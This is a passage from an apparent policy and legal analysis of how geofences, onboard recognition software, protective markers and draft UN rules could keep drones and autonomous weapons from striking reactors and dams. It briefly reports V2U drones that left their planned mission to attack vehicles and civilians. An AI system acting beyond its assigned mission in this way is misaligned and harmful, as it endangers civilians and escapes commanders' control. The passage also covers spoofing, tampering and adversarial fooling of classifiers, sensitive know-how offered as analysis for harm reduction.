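All these calculations assume that the position error stays within a known limit, but false satellite signals can push it past that limit. If the receiver is wrong by five kilometres, an 890-metre buffer is useless, and the fence may turn the drone away from empty ground and towards the plant. Safeguard compares two satellite sources and ends the flight if either fails or they disagree too much. That is sensible on a test range, but over Ukraine it would bring down a large share of any raid. Two satellite receivers can also be wrong in the same way, so a camera gives a more independent check.

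The map can be wrong even when the drone's position is right. NASA's engineers applied the aviation industry's standards for navigation data, which cover whether the data are accurate, complete and current, and whether every change can be traced to its origin. Military databases sometimes lack the data needed for a geofence. The American no-strike list requires coordinates for each site but not its outline, so somebody would have to draw the boundary and know what the site depends on. A polygon around the reactors and turbine halls at Zaporizhzhia would leave out the coal-fired station's switchyard, through which the plant receives its last power line.

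A manufacturer, a field technician or an enemy with access to the supply chain may also alter the software. The Pentagon's 2012 directive listed coding errors, cyber attacks, jamming, spoofing and human error among the causes of failure in such weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Its successor calls for cybersecurity and anti-tamper mechanisms, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Anti-tamper mechanisms resist or record attempts to change a device.

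A commander can remove a fence without tampering with anything. Armies will insist on this power, and they have legitimate reasons to, because a site can lose its protection under Article 56 and troops may come under fire from inside a fenced area. The unit at Tabqa appears to have used its emergency exception when there was no emergency. An override that required a senior officer's code and recorded its use would be harder to abuse and would leave evidence for an inquiry.

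The fence also controls only the drone's flight. If gunners hit a drone 700 metres from a plant, the wreck may glide across the line. If the warhead goes off just outside the buffer, a few fragments may still reach the site.

### Preventing error and preventing intent

A sceptic can reasonably argue that a government that wants to hit a reactor will not install the fence, or will order its removal, so the fence restrains only those who did not want to hit the reactor anyway. The American directive illustrates the problem. It ties a weapon to the area the commander intends, so a weapon that hits the switchyard has complied if the commander intended to hit it.

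A geofence that users can switch off can still prevent strikes they did not intend. Someone who wants to avoid a plant can enter the wrong coordinates, choose a careless route or lose track of a drone when the video breaks up. Safety engineers do not regard a device as useless because its owner could disconnect it, and most drivers keep their seat belts fastened. Some of the 22 drones around the South Ukraine plant in September 2025 came within half a kilometre of the site. If they were on their way to other targets, a 600-metre buffer would have turned them away or kept the planner from choosing that route.

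A keep-in fence is most useful for drones that choose their own targets. A planner who launches one does not know what it will strike, so setting the fence may be the only decision a person makes about where it strikes. CSIS describes V2U drones that left their planned mission to attack a group of vehicles and civilians. If no person was steering them, this is the kind of behaviour a keep-in fence should prevent.

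The law gives willing users another reason to install geofences. Article 57 requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and storing a few thousand coordinates on a flight computer costs almost nothing. Once one army has shown that a geofence works on a cheap drone, other armies will find it harder to claim that the precaution was not feasible. The duty would be weaker for a small piloted drone without a satellite receiver, because a geofence would require extra hardware.

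A fence would also change what outsiders can infer from a strike. A government whose drone hits a cooling tower can now plausibly blame jamming. If it had announced fences on all its long-range drones, the same hit would suggest either a serious failure or that the strike was ordered. Some governments would prefer to keep the excuse of jamming, so refusing to install fences would not prove that a government intends to hit reactors, but it would be a reason to ask questions.

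Geofences have drawbacks even for a military willing to use them. Planners who trust the fence may check their routes less carefully, as people often do when they have an automatic backup. A defender who knows where the fence runs could also park launchers inside it. Under Article 56, defenders are already supposed to try to avoid this, and the attacker could respond by lifting the fence at that site, which would return the decision about whether to strike there to a commander.

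How useful a geofence is therefore depends on how many strikes are mistakes. On the public evidence, the strikes on the turbine hall at Zaporizhzhia and the generator at Barakah were probably not mistakes. The blast on the Zaporizhzhia perimeter road and the hit on the Kursk cooling tower may have been. The near misses at the South Ukraine plant are a better argument for geofences than any of the hits, because there were far more near misses than hits.

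### Showing a rival that the fence is there

A geofence that only its owner can inspect does not reassure anyone else. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) analyse how a state can make a promise of restraint believable to its rivals. They write about a country that gains overwhelming power from advanced AI, but the theory comes from ordinary international relations. A state can tie its hands, for example by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. It can also offer what they call a "foreclosure guarantee", a step after which breaking the promise becomes very difficult or impossible. Both have to survive changes in leadership and in what the state stands to gain, because a sincere promise may not bind the next commander.

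Some of this is easier for reactors than for the case they discuss, where they worry that the gain from breaking the promise would outweigh any ordinary penalty. An attacker who damages a reactor usually gains less, because it deprives the enemy of roughly 1,000 megawatts of generating capacity and risks contamination on its own side. A moderate diplomatic penalty might therefore be enough to make a public promise credible.

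One way to guarantee that a drone keeps its geofence would be to build hardware that cannot fly without it. A partial precedent is the HIMARS rocket launchers that the United States gave Ukraine in 2022, which it reportedly modified so that they could not fire long-range missiles. But in that case the supplier imposed the limit on another country. A country that builds its own drones can always build some without the geofence.

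Inspectors could reduce that doubt by sampling. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could choose one of the other side's deployed missiles and confirm how many warheads it carried. With drones, they might pick airframes at random from a depot and test whether each one rejects a protected coordinate. If a tenth of the stock had no fence, 22 random tests would find at least one such drone about 90% of the time. If one in a hundred had none, the same chance of finding one would take about 230 tests. But a missile force numbers in the hundreds, stays in known silos and changes slowly, whereas factories and workshops build thousands of attack drones each month. A technician could also load different software the day after the inspection.

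Digital signatures deal with part of this problem. A chip in the drone can calculate a short code from the installed software and sign it with a secret key. The code changes if anyone alters the software, so a rival can check it without seeing the program. But designers of military electronics usually build in tamper resistance to keep out enemies and careless users. In an agreement between rivals, the party most likely to remove the geofence is the government that owns the drone, which also controls the factory and the keys. Handing the keys to an outside body such as the IAEA would solve that, but few armies would let an outsider decide which software their weapons can run.

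Each side in a war collects the other's wreckage, which gives it another way to inspect the other's weapons. Ukrainian specialists read the unencrypted memory of the Molniya that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. If a drone stored its geofence in readable form, an enemy that recovered it could confirm that the promised boundaries were there. An army normally wants nothing in a captured weapon to be readable, but a designer could leave the list of protected sites open and encrypt the rest. Both sides know where the reactors are, so disclosing the boundaries around them would give away little.

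Wreckage is an imperfect sample because it comes only from drones that crashed or were shot down, and a government could leave the fence off for a single attack. Still, a pattern across several hundred wrecks would be hard to fake, and it would show whether an army normally fits the fence. The enemy needs to know that to judge the risk of an accidental strike. Wreckage can't rule out a deliberate attack on a reactor, so the enemy would have to rely on the attacker's reasons not to order one.

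## Weapons built to recognise and spare protected sites

A geofence fails when a drone loses track of its position, which is also when the drone is most likely to hit something by accident. Image recognition can identify a dam without position data. Some engineers have therefore proposed weapons that hold fire when their sensors detect a protected site or receive a signal that the site sends out.

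### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology demonstrated a program they called an ethical governor, with funding from the US Army. Arkin borrowed the name from the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. The program sits between the software that proposes an attack and the mechanism that releases the weapon, and it checks every proposed attack against a stored list of rules:

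fire only if the target is identified AND no prohibition applies AND at least one obligation applies AND the expected civilian harm is acceptable

The prohibitions come from the law of war and from the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders about when it may fire. The obligations come from the mission, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. Without such an order, the governor withholds fire even if nothing forbids the attack. A target counts as identified when the software's certainty passes a threshold that people set before the mission.

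Arkin's published examples protect hospitals and cultural property. A rule for dams could take the same form, "target identified AND target near a dam". If commanders defined "near" as within 500 metres, three enemy trucks that an armed drone found 200 metres from an earth dam would meet this condition.

1. The recognition software is 95% certain that the trucks are an enemy convoy. The threshold is 90%, so the target is identified.
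2. The governor turns the sensor data and the stored map into statements that are true or false. "Target inside the permitted area" is true, "target near a hospital" is false and "target near a dam" is true.
3. It checks the prohibitions first. One applies, so it blocks the attack. It never reaches the order to attack convoys, and it does not weigh the value of the trucks against the danger to the valley.
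4. It reports the rule that blocked the attack to the operator and to the planning software, and the drone carries on with its mission.
5. The trucks drive on, and the governor runs the whole check again. Two kilometres past the dam no prohibition applies and the order to attack convoys does. The governor then looks for the weapon and release point that would do the least harm. In the prototype's invented figures, a 500-pound guided bomb is 90% effective against a small convoy but endangers civilians within 2,000 feet. If a farm lies inside that radius and the convoy has low priority, the governor falls back on a Hellfire missile, which endangers civilians within 20 feet but is only 20% effective.

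Step 3 resembles Article 56 in leaving out military advantage, but it is cruder than the treaty because it would also block a burst of machine-gun fire that could not damage the dam. A programmer could add warhead size as a condition, and somebody would then have to set a distance for each weapon.

Changing a stored prohibition based on the law of war would require permission from two people. At Tabqa, a single unit could call its own attack an emergency. This rule would have made that harder, unless both people belonged to the unit.

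Arkin's team tested the governor only in simulation. In one run, the governor stopped a drone from attacking enemy soldiers at a funeral because they were in a cemetery. In another, it found a release point that spared a hospital and a block of flats but might have killed the people in a taxi. The simulator supplied the facts about each scene, and Arkin acknowledged that the design assumes accurate recognition of targets. The runs show that the rules work when the inputs are right, but they don't measure how often a drone would fail to recognise a real dam through haze.

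Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, objected that a finite list of rules cannot cover every situation on a battlefield, so the governor would block many lawful attacks. Another objection was that the governor cannot learn. The first objection is weaker for dams and reactors than for most targets, because the treaty's list has only three entries. It isn't obvious that a safeguard should learn, since it might learn exceptions. Musandu would accept unsupervised learning by a weapon only for checking or restraining attacks, never for starting them.

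Newer software has revived similar ideas. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering AI agents, a term it uses to include autonomous weapons, and checking each act as it happens against machine-readable legal rules.

### Software that can only withhold fire

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, thought that Arkin's approach was too ambitious, because reasoning about everything the law permits, including proportionality, is hard, and software that tries may introduce fatal errors of its own. They proposed "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI, which would recognise only a short list of things that nobody may attack, such as the Red Cross emblem, protected places and people who are surrendering. Planners would choose the target as usual, and the weapon would abort if its sensors detected something protected that the planners had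 not expected.

One example used to argue for MinAI is a guided bomb that hits a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses it. The idea is appealing because MinAI never proposes an attack, so its mistakes should not create new victims. That is nearly right, but an aborted missile still has to come down somewhere, and a drone that turns away from a dam could crash into the village below.

MinAI covers only "unexpected" protected sites, so it would not have stopped the bombs at Tabqa, where the planners knew that they were bombing a dam. At Minab the records labelled a school as a military building, and a camera that recognised a playground might have caught the mistake. MinAI also leaves people to apply the exception in Article 56, since a commander who has decided that a dam has lost its protection can knowingly attack it.

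There is some evidence that mistakes like the one at Minab are common. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military forces harmed civilians. In the great majority, people missed signs that civilians were present or mistook them for fighters. Hospitals attacked in Afghanistan and Yemen were on no-strike lists at the time. Most of the hospital attacks in Yemen were short-notice strikes, in which staff have the least time to consult a list and a check on board the weapon would help most.

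### What anyone has built so far

Devitt and colleagues ran an open-source detector, a program that draws labelled boxes around objects in video, on footage of a military field hospital. It detected red crosses on tents and trucks. The software could classify a tent as medical when the box for a cross lay inside the box for the tent. Two Australian companies trained a similar program to recognise surrender, such as a person carrying a white flag, or two people with their hands up and a rifle lying apart from them. Devitt and colleagues show sample images but report no error rates, and they do not say at what distances or in what weather the programs work. Neither trial included a dam, a reactor or a chemical tank.

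Big installations ought to be easier to recognise than people. DIOR, a public collection of aerial images for training detectors, labels dams, chimneys and storage tanks. But those pictures were taken from directly overhead, mostly in good light, whereas an attack drone approaches low and at an angle. Some of the most important things to spare are also the hardest to recognise. The transformer that feeds a reactor's cooling pumps looks like any other transformer, so a drone trained to avoid the containment dome could still hit the switchyard. A round tank of ammonia can look like a round tank of diesel.

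*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* also points out that a weapon's reliability depends on its surroundings, and that a sandstorm or snowstorm can ruin that reliability within an hour. Designers therefore have to decide what the weapon does when its camera shows nothing useful. If it attacks anyway, the safeguard fails in fog. If it aborts, a defender can protect an ammunition dump with a smoke generator. For ordinary targets, most armies would surely choose to attack. Near a known reactor they could choose to abort, because they would miss few lawful targets by doing so.

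### False alarms and false emblems

A false alarm is a lawful attack that the software cancels. Devitt and colleagues expect these to be infrequent, but protected sites are so rare among targets that even a low false-alarm rate can cancel many lawful attacks for each site saved. Suppose an army plans to attack 10,000 aim points, ten of which are protected sites mistaken for military ones. Software that catches 90% of such mistakes saves nine sites. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the lawful targets, it cancels about 200 lawful attacks, or 22 for every site it saves. Many commanders would switch it off within a month. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it cancels about ten lawful attacks, roughly one for each site saved, which is much easier to defend. Nobody has published evidence that current software can reach that rate from a moving drone.

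The trade-off looks better for reactors and large dams, because the software can check camera images against a list of known sites. If it identifies a cooling tower 300 kilometres from the nearest plant, it is probably wrong. The same check helps against an enemy who imitates a protected site. An enemy can paint a red cross on a depot overnight, but a real hydroelectric dam takes years to build and would probably be on the list already.

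Galliott and Scholz have other answers to enemies who fake protected status to avoid attack. Such pretence can be perfidy, a form of deceit that Protocol I prohibits, and a weapon that aborts its attack can log what it detected so that investigators can compare the location with the Red Cross's records. This requires the log to survive. A one-way drone that aborts and crashes behind enemy lines leaves its log with the enemy, unless it has a data link. Devitt and colleagues add that software should notice when a red cross appears on something shaped like a tank.

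A subtler trick is to fool the software without fooling people. In one experiment, researchers added marks resembling wear and tear to stop signs, and a classifier labelled every sign as a 45-mile-an-hour limit. Galliott and Scholz point out that detectors tested by a second team on the same signs detected a stop sign every time, and they conclude that such tricks would be hard to carry out outside the laboratory. That was already doubtful when their article appeared, because members of the first team had reported in August 2018 that they had used posters and stickers to hide a stop sign from a detector in most frames of a video, including outdoors. An army could use the same method to make software classify a warehouse as a protected site while it looks normal to a human observer.

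Cameras also can't establish whether a power station gives "regular, significant and direct support" to military operations. Steam rising from a cooling tower suggests that the plant is running, but no image shows who uses the electricity. MinAI's designers can leave that question to the planners. Arkin's governor would need a person to tell it that the plant has lost its protection.

### Three orange circles

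Marking a site can make it easier to recognise. Annex I to Protocol I provides a sign for works containing dangerous forces, three bright orange circles of equal size in a row, one radius apart. Marking is optional. Zeith and Giorgou stress that unmarked sites have the same protection, so programming a weapon to treat a missing sign as permission to attack would be a legal error. They think a party that wants its dams and reactors respected would do well to mark them clearly and send the enemy a list of them through the ICRC or another neutral intermediary. Deliberate misuse of the sign can be a grave breach of the Protocol.

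The sign appears to be little used. There is no public count of the sites that display it, and the published accounts of the strikes at Zaporizhzhia, Kursk, Bushehr and Barakah do not mention it.

The orange-circle sign dates from a time when aircrew might identify a site by eye. A thermal camera forms its picture from the heat that surfaces give off. Orange and white paint at the same temperature give off almost the same amount, so the painted sign is nearly invisible to the camera at night. In sunshine the orange circles may be slightly warmer than a white background and show up faintly. Devitt and colleagues make the same criticism of the red cross, which may not stand out to a pilot using an infrared sensor.

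The treaty's annex offers a partial remedy by allowing owners to light the sign at night or make it from materials that "technical means of detection" can recognise. Bare metal foil would work because it gives off little heat of its own and reflects the cold sky, so it looks dark in a thermal image. Armies already put similar panels on their vehicles so that their own side doesn't shoot at them.

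The sign's size is another difficulty. A drone flying at 50 metres a second has to start turning about 600 metres away to stay well clear of a site. At that distance, a cheap camera with 640 pixels across a 40-degree view covers about 65 centimetres per pixel. If a detector needs ten pixels across each circle, the circles must be 6.5 metres wide and the whole sign 26 metres long. A dam or turbine hall has room for that, but a transformer does not. The simplest long-range drones, which are the most likely to stray, carry no camera.

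### Signed digital markers

A radio signal can reach a weapon through darkness and cloud. Zeith and Giorgou note that warring parties may agree to use radio or electronic signals as an additional way to identify works containing dangerous forces, so the law already allows for a digital marker. The main difficulty is making a marker that an enemy would trust.

*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way for weapons to verify that a medical site is protected, modelled on the certificates that let a web browser check that a bank's site is genuine. An ammonia works could use roughly the same scheme by creating a pair of matching digital keys, one secret and one public. A trusted body would check that the works exists, then sign a certificate containing the public key, the site's coordinates and an expiry date. Every participating army would load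 the trusted body's own public key into its weapons. A drone that received the certificate could then verify the signature without a data link, and nobody could forge a certificate without the trusted body's secret key.

An enemy could still record the works' signal and replay it from an arms depot, so the certificate has to contain coordinates. The weapon must compare them with the place the signal is coming from, which requires knowing its own position. A digital marker therefore has part of the same weakness as a geofence. Hinck and colleagues propose combining several signals. The weapon would locate a radar beacon at the site, look up that position in a database and then exchange a short-range radio message with a tag there before breaking off its attack.

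The trusted body revokes a marker by publishing a signed statement that its certificate is no longer valid. Web browsers can check for such a statement in seconds, but a drone without a data link has only the information its crew loaded before launch. Short expiry dates would limit this problem, since a drone could accept a revoked one-day certificate for at most a day.

The message also has to be short. Hinck and colleagues put an ordinary web certificate at one to two kilobytes. Sending two kilobytes over a jam-resistant link carrying 1,000 bits a second would take 16 seconds, while a drone flying at 50 metres a second covered 800 metres. A version containing only an identity number, coordinates, an expiry date and the signature would fit into about 100 bytes and take less than a second.

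Hinck and colleagues also considered a blockchain, a shared record that no single body controls, but preferred a central authority such as the ICRC, because the ICRC already has that role for the traditional emblem. Whiteflag, a free protocol that Devitt and colleagues describe, uses a blockchain. Its message types include protective signs and markers for infrastructure such as power plants. Its developers had tested it only on simulated traffic and a test network.

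A central authority could punish misuse by revoking every marker a warring party holds. That makes some sense for field hospitals, but it would be a bad idea for reactors, because it would endanger people downwind who had no part in the misuse. The authority would also have to decide whose application to accept for an occupied site such as the Zaporizhzhia plant, which Ukraine owns and Russia controls.

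### The ICRC's digital emblem

Since 2020 the ICRC has been developing a digital version of the red cross, red crescent and red crystal. It would mark the computers of hospitals and relief organisations so that military hackers, or the malicious software they release, could recognise them and leave them alone. One published design lets an attacker check for the emblem without revealing that an attack is under way, since few attackers would check otherwise. In October 2024 the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, where governments also vote, encouraged the ICRC to continue. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the technical standards of the internet, set up a working group on digital emblems.

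The ICRC's project is still at the stage of standards and consultation, and it covers only the ICRC's own emblems, not the orange circles. No treaty recognises a digital emblem, and no army has announced a weapon that checks for one. A common internet format could carry other protective signs, but governments would have to decide to use it for dams and reactors. It would then be most useful against cyberattacks on a plant's control systems. A drone in flight doesn't connect to the plant's servers, so a marker for drones would have to be a radio beacon or an entry in the planner's database.

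The database entry is enough for a large dam. A beacon makes more sense where the danger moves or changes, as with a train carrying chlorine or a crew repairing a power line. A beacon could also report whether an ammonia tank is full, which satellite images do not show. But the owner would have good reason to report the tank as full all year, and the enemy would soon assume that the owner was doing so.

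### Does a marker help the attacker?

Hospital staff have reason to fear that a marker will draw fire. Devitt and colleagues cite investigations that found Russia and Syria had deliberately attacked medical sites in Syria. A reactor's location is already public, so a marker reveals almost nothing. The worry is more serious for a small chemical store or a shipment of radioactive material. Whiteflag can encrypt its messages for chosen readers, but a marker protects a site only if the enemy can read it.

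Even at a reactor, a radio beacon carries a risk that a painted sign does not, because a drone that has lost satellite navigation to jamming could steer towards the beacon. Placing the beacons a few kilometres outside the plant, each transmitting the coordinates of the area to avoid, would reduce this risk, though a drone could still work out its position from several of them.

Hinck and colleagues also warn that an attacker could jam the beacon, or ignore it and blame a software fault. Misuse of the beacon would be hard to expose, because a radio signal can't be photographed and a drone's operators may never learn that it turned away.

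### Must a person decide when the weapon fires?

Lawyers disagree about whether software may make the checks that Article 57 of Protocol I requires before and during an attack. The ICRC holds that people must make these judgements, and that any AI they use must preserve their ability to do so. Jensen, who thinks machines could one day make the checks, points out that the parties to the CCW, the Geneva forum on conventional weapons, have never accepted that the law requires human involvement in selecting and attacking targets. The legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, whom Jensen quotes, sees the law's focus on humans as a product of its history, not an inherent feature. Britain has argued that control comes from many safeguards over a weapon's whole life, from design to use, and not only when it selects a target.

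The wording of Article 57 partly supports each side. The duty to verify targets falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which suggests people. The duty to cancel does not specify who must act, only that an attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military or is "subject to special protection", as dams and nuclear power stations are. Software that recognised a dam and aborted the attack would meet this requirement, and could do so after it was too late for a person to intervene.

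Lawyers disagree about whether a person must have chosen the particular target, but probably not about whether a person must make a decision at the moment of firing. A planner who sends a one-way drone to fixed coordinates makes no decision when it arrives four hours later, and few lawyers think this alone makes the attack unlawful. The ICRC's objection hardly applies to MinAI, which leaves the choice of target to a person. It applies fully to a drone that finds its own targets and relies on something like Arkin's governor to reject the bad ones.

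*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) defends autonomous weapons against the charge that they cannot tell lawful targets from protected ones. It argues that critics define them too broadly and misread the principle, which forbids indiscriminate attacks and attacks directed at civilians. This defence is less useful near a reactor. Even if an occasional recognition error does not breach the principle of distinction, the test under Article 56 is whether an attack "may cause" a release, so a commander who sends a target-seeking drone close to a plant must take the drone's known errors into account.

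The moral objection doesn't depend on error rates. The ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) opens with Pope Leo XIV's warning that leaving decisions about force to machines undermines any justification for war. It calls for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons designed to target people and strictly limit the rest. Galliott and Scholz object to a complete ban on AI in weapons because it could rule out software that saves lives. These positions are closer than they sound, since a treaty could restrict software that selects targets and still allow software that only cancels attacks.

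Galliott and Scholz also suggest a way to spread such software without a new treaty. Article 36 of Protocol I obliges states to review whether a new weapon would be unlawful, and the ICRC's commentary extends this to existing weapons that a state modifies significantly. Galliott and Scholz would make the ability to recognise protected objects a recommended standard in those reviews. They would also publish the code and training images so that poorer armies could afford the software and researchers could keep trying to fool it. But open code would also show an enemy which patterns make a weapon abort, so an army that cares about hitting military targets has good reason to keep at least the final version secret.

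## Limits on place and target in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on a binding rule. Their recent drafts would have commanders limit where such a weapon may search and what it may strike, as aircrews already do with the search box of a Brimstone missile. If adopted in a treaty, those limits would be the main international control on target-seeking weapons that fly near reactors, dams or ammonia tanks.

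### The forum and its rolling text

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), to which states add protocols on particular weapons, such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites the Guardian's finding that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The closest it has come is a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions.

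In 2023 the parties asked a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to write "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a single draft, which diplomats called the rolling text, and revised it as the talks went on.

The 18 December version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which it describes as weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in. Piloted drones and drones sent to fixed coordinates do not fit that description, so even a strong protocol on autonomous weapons would not cover them.

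### From "military objectives by nature" to a list of examples

The December text has two measures on place and target. Under the first, states should make sure the people using a weapon can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements" (single attacks on a target). Under the second, states should keep the weapon within "a defined perimeter" and use it only against "military objects". Both measures use "should", which in diplomatic drafting recommends but does not oblige.

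The legal term is "military objective", not "military objects", and the difference can decide what a weapon may hit. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says that earlier versions restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. It cites the December paragraph as an example, although that paragraph uses only the phrase "military objects". Other things become military objectives through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers in the morning and only civilians by the time the weapon strikes.

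A dam, power station or fertiliser works is not a military objective by nature, and can become one only through its location or an army's use of it. The ICRC's restriction would therefore stop autonomous weapons from targeting any of them, without a lawyer having to determine whether the electricity or nitric acid went to the army. It would also protect chemical works, which Article 56 of Additional Protocol I does not. A commander could still order an attack on such a site with a weapon whose target a person had chosen.

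The limits became less detailed in 2026. The July draft still restricted "type of target, time, space, and number of engagements", according to Bonnie Docherty's summary in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), but it no longer restricted targets to objectives that are military by nature. At the last session, which opened on 31 August, the chair circulated new wording that also dropped the limit on the number of engagements. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate, records Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asking for that limit to be restored. Norway argued that making a weapon stop for new authorisation after a set number of attacks was a practical way to keep it in line with what its commander had intended.

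Delegates also disagreed about whether the limits were duties. Israel wanted to introduce them with "can include, where appropriate" and called them practical tools for complying with the law. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. Pakistan warned against turning them into a list from which states could choose. Earlier in the same debate, the ICRC had said that the limits were already very general, since they set no maximum area or time, and that making them optional would make them meaningless.

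The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the group's report, and the final version no longer mentions predictability or reliability. The organisation does not list limits on targets, time and area among the losses. The omission of reliability is serious near a reactor, where a commander needs to know how often the weapon mistakes one object for another.

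Neither the December text nor the ICRC's August paper mentions dams, nuclear plants or works containing dangerous forces. Israel, Nigeria and Norway proposed changes to the limits but did not ask for such a mention. The text requires compliance with IHL, but Article 56 of Protocol I binds only states that have joined the protocol. Turkey, which has not joined, said on the final day that the report's "must" clauses bind each state only as far as its existing obligations go, according to a United Nations transcript.

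The CCW has a precedent for limits based on place. Its protocol on incendiary weapons prohibits dropping them from aircraft on a military objective located within a concentration of civilians, even if the objective is otherwise a lawful target. A similar clause could bar autonomous weapons from searching for targets near a reactor.

### The ICRC's limits and the Pentagon's

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) sets out a two-tier approach. States would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration, scale and situation of use. The table compares this with the December text and the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons.

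| Limit | December 2025 text | ICRC | US directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of target | "Military objects" | Military objectives by nature, never people | No general limit |
| Area | A defined perimeter of any size | A limit, size not fixed | The area the commander and operator intend |
| Time | A limit, length not fixed | A limit, length not fixed | The timeframe the commander and operator intend |
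| Number of attacks | A limit, number not fixed | A limit, number not fixed | No separate limit |
| Situations of use | No separate limit | A limit | Other operational constraints that the commander and operator intend |
| Legal force | Recommendation | Binding treaty | Pentagon policy |

The American limits follow the commander's intentions, and the Pentagon can change them without consulting anyone abroad.

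At the March session, American diplomats refused the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Many delegations thought the American phrase too weak to protect civilians. Varella also quotes the reported wording of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which bars its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or "Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon could therefore loosen the part of this restriction that rests on Department policy by changing that policy.

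### Hunting radars 20 kilometres from a reactor

Suppose a commander bound by Protocol I wants to destroy four air defence radars about 20 kilometres from a working reactor. The commander has ten loitering munitions that home on radar signals, as the Israeli Harpy does. Each flies at 50 metres a second and can search for two hours.

The commander first has to know whether the limits apply. In den Bosch recorded his understanding that a weapon counts as autonomous if it picks its targets from a category, such as any radar of a certain model. He distinguished this from a "specific group of targets" that people have already chosen, such as one formation. A commander who sends the munitions against one battery that scouts have found could therefore argue that none of the limits apply, even if the battery has since moved. But in this case the munitions will attack any matching radar, so the limits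 do apply.

The commander must specify which signals the munitions may attack. Airport and weather radars are fairly easy to exclude because their signals differ from those of air defence radars. But the battery guarding the reactor may use the same radar model as the four batteries at the front. Its radar is a military objective by nature, so the munition could attack it even under the ICRC's restriction. Article 56 protects the battery as long as it only defends the plant, but a munition that homes in on radar signals cannot detect whether it does.

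A search circle with a radius of 25 kilometres around the four radars would satisfy a requirement to limit geographical scope but would include the reactor. A 15-kilometre circle would stop five kilometres short of it. The draft does not favour either circle, so the commander would have to find the reason for choosing the smaller one in existing law. That law requires feasible precautions and forbids attacks on military objectives near a plant if the attacks may cause a release.

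**Duration.** A munition covers the 20 kilometres to the reactor in under seven minutes, so a time limit by itself gives the plant almost no protection. It does limit how far errors can grow. A truck-mounted radar can move 20 kilometres in half an hour, and a munition without a satellite signal drifts further off course the longer it flies. With the drift assumed earlier for cheap inertial sensors, 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes, the error would reach the full five-kilometre margin after about 17 minutes. A two-hour limit is therefore reasonable for a munition with a reliable position fix but far too long for one without. The commander should set the munition to abort after perhaps ten minutes without a reliable fix. The December text supports this indirectly, since it also calls for weapons that people can deactivate in time or that can neutralise themselves.

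**Number of engagements.** If the first four of the ten munitions destroy the four radars, the other six will keep searching, and whatever they find next will be something the commander did not know about, possibly the radar at the plant. Sending ten munitions against four radars is still normal practice, because some will miss and the defenders will shoot others down. If the munitions can communicate, the commander can call off the rest after four hits. Otherwise, the commander can limit the number of attacks only by launching fewer munitions or sending them in waves.

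A strike could respect all four limits and still endanger the reactor. One of the radars may be parked 15 kilometres from the plant's fence, under the power line that supplies the plant's cooling pumps. The strike would hit the right type of target in the right place and at the right time, but fragments from the warhead could cut the line. The ICRC's limit on situations of use could cover this case if states spelled it out, and the commander could then exclude a strip along each line from the search area. The December text prohibits using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. That might lead a careful commander to exclude the same strips, but a careless one would probably not check where the lines run.

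### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 for a conference held every five years, with the expert group's report before them. Most wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) describes a plan by a coalition of 50 states, led by Ireland, for 25 days of negotiation in 2027. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama also wanted a protocol within a year. According to Jurist, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

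Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. In September its delegate had told a preparatory meeting that Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that such weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control (transcript in United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The United States preferred voluntary norms and national controls. It had already voted against a UN resolution on military AI, saying the resolution risked leading to global governance of the technology (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

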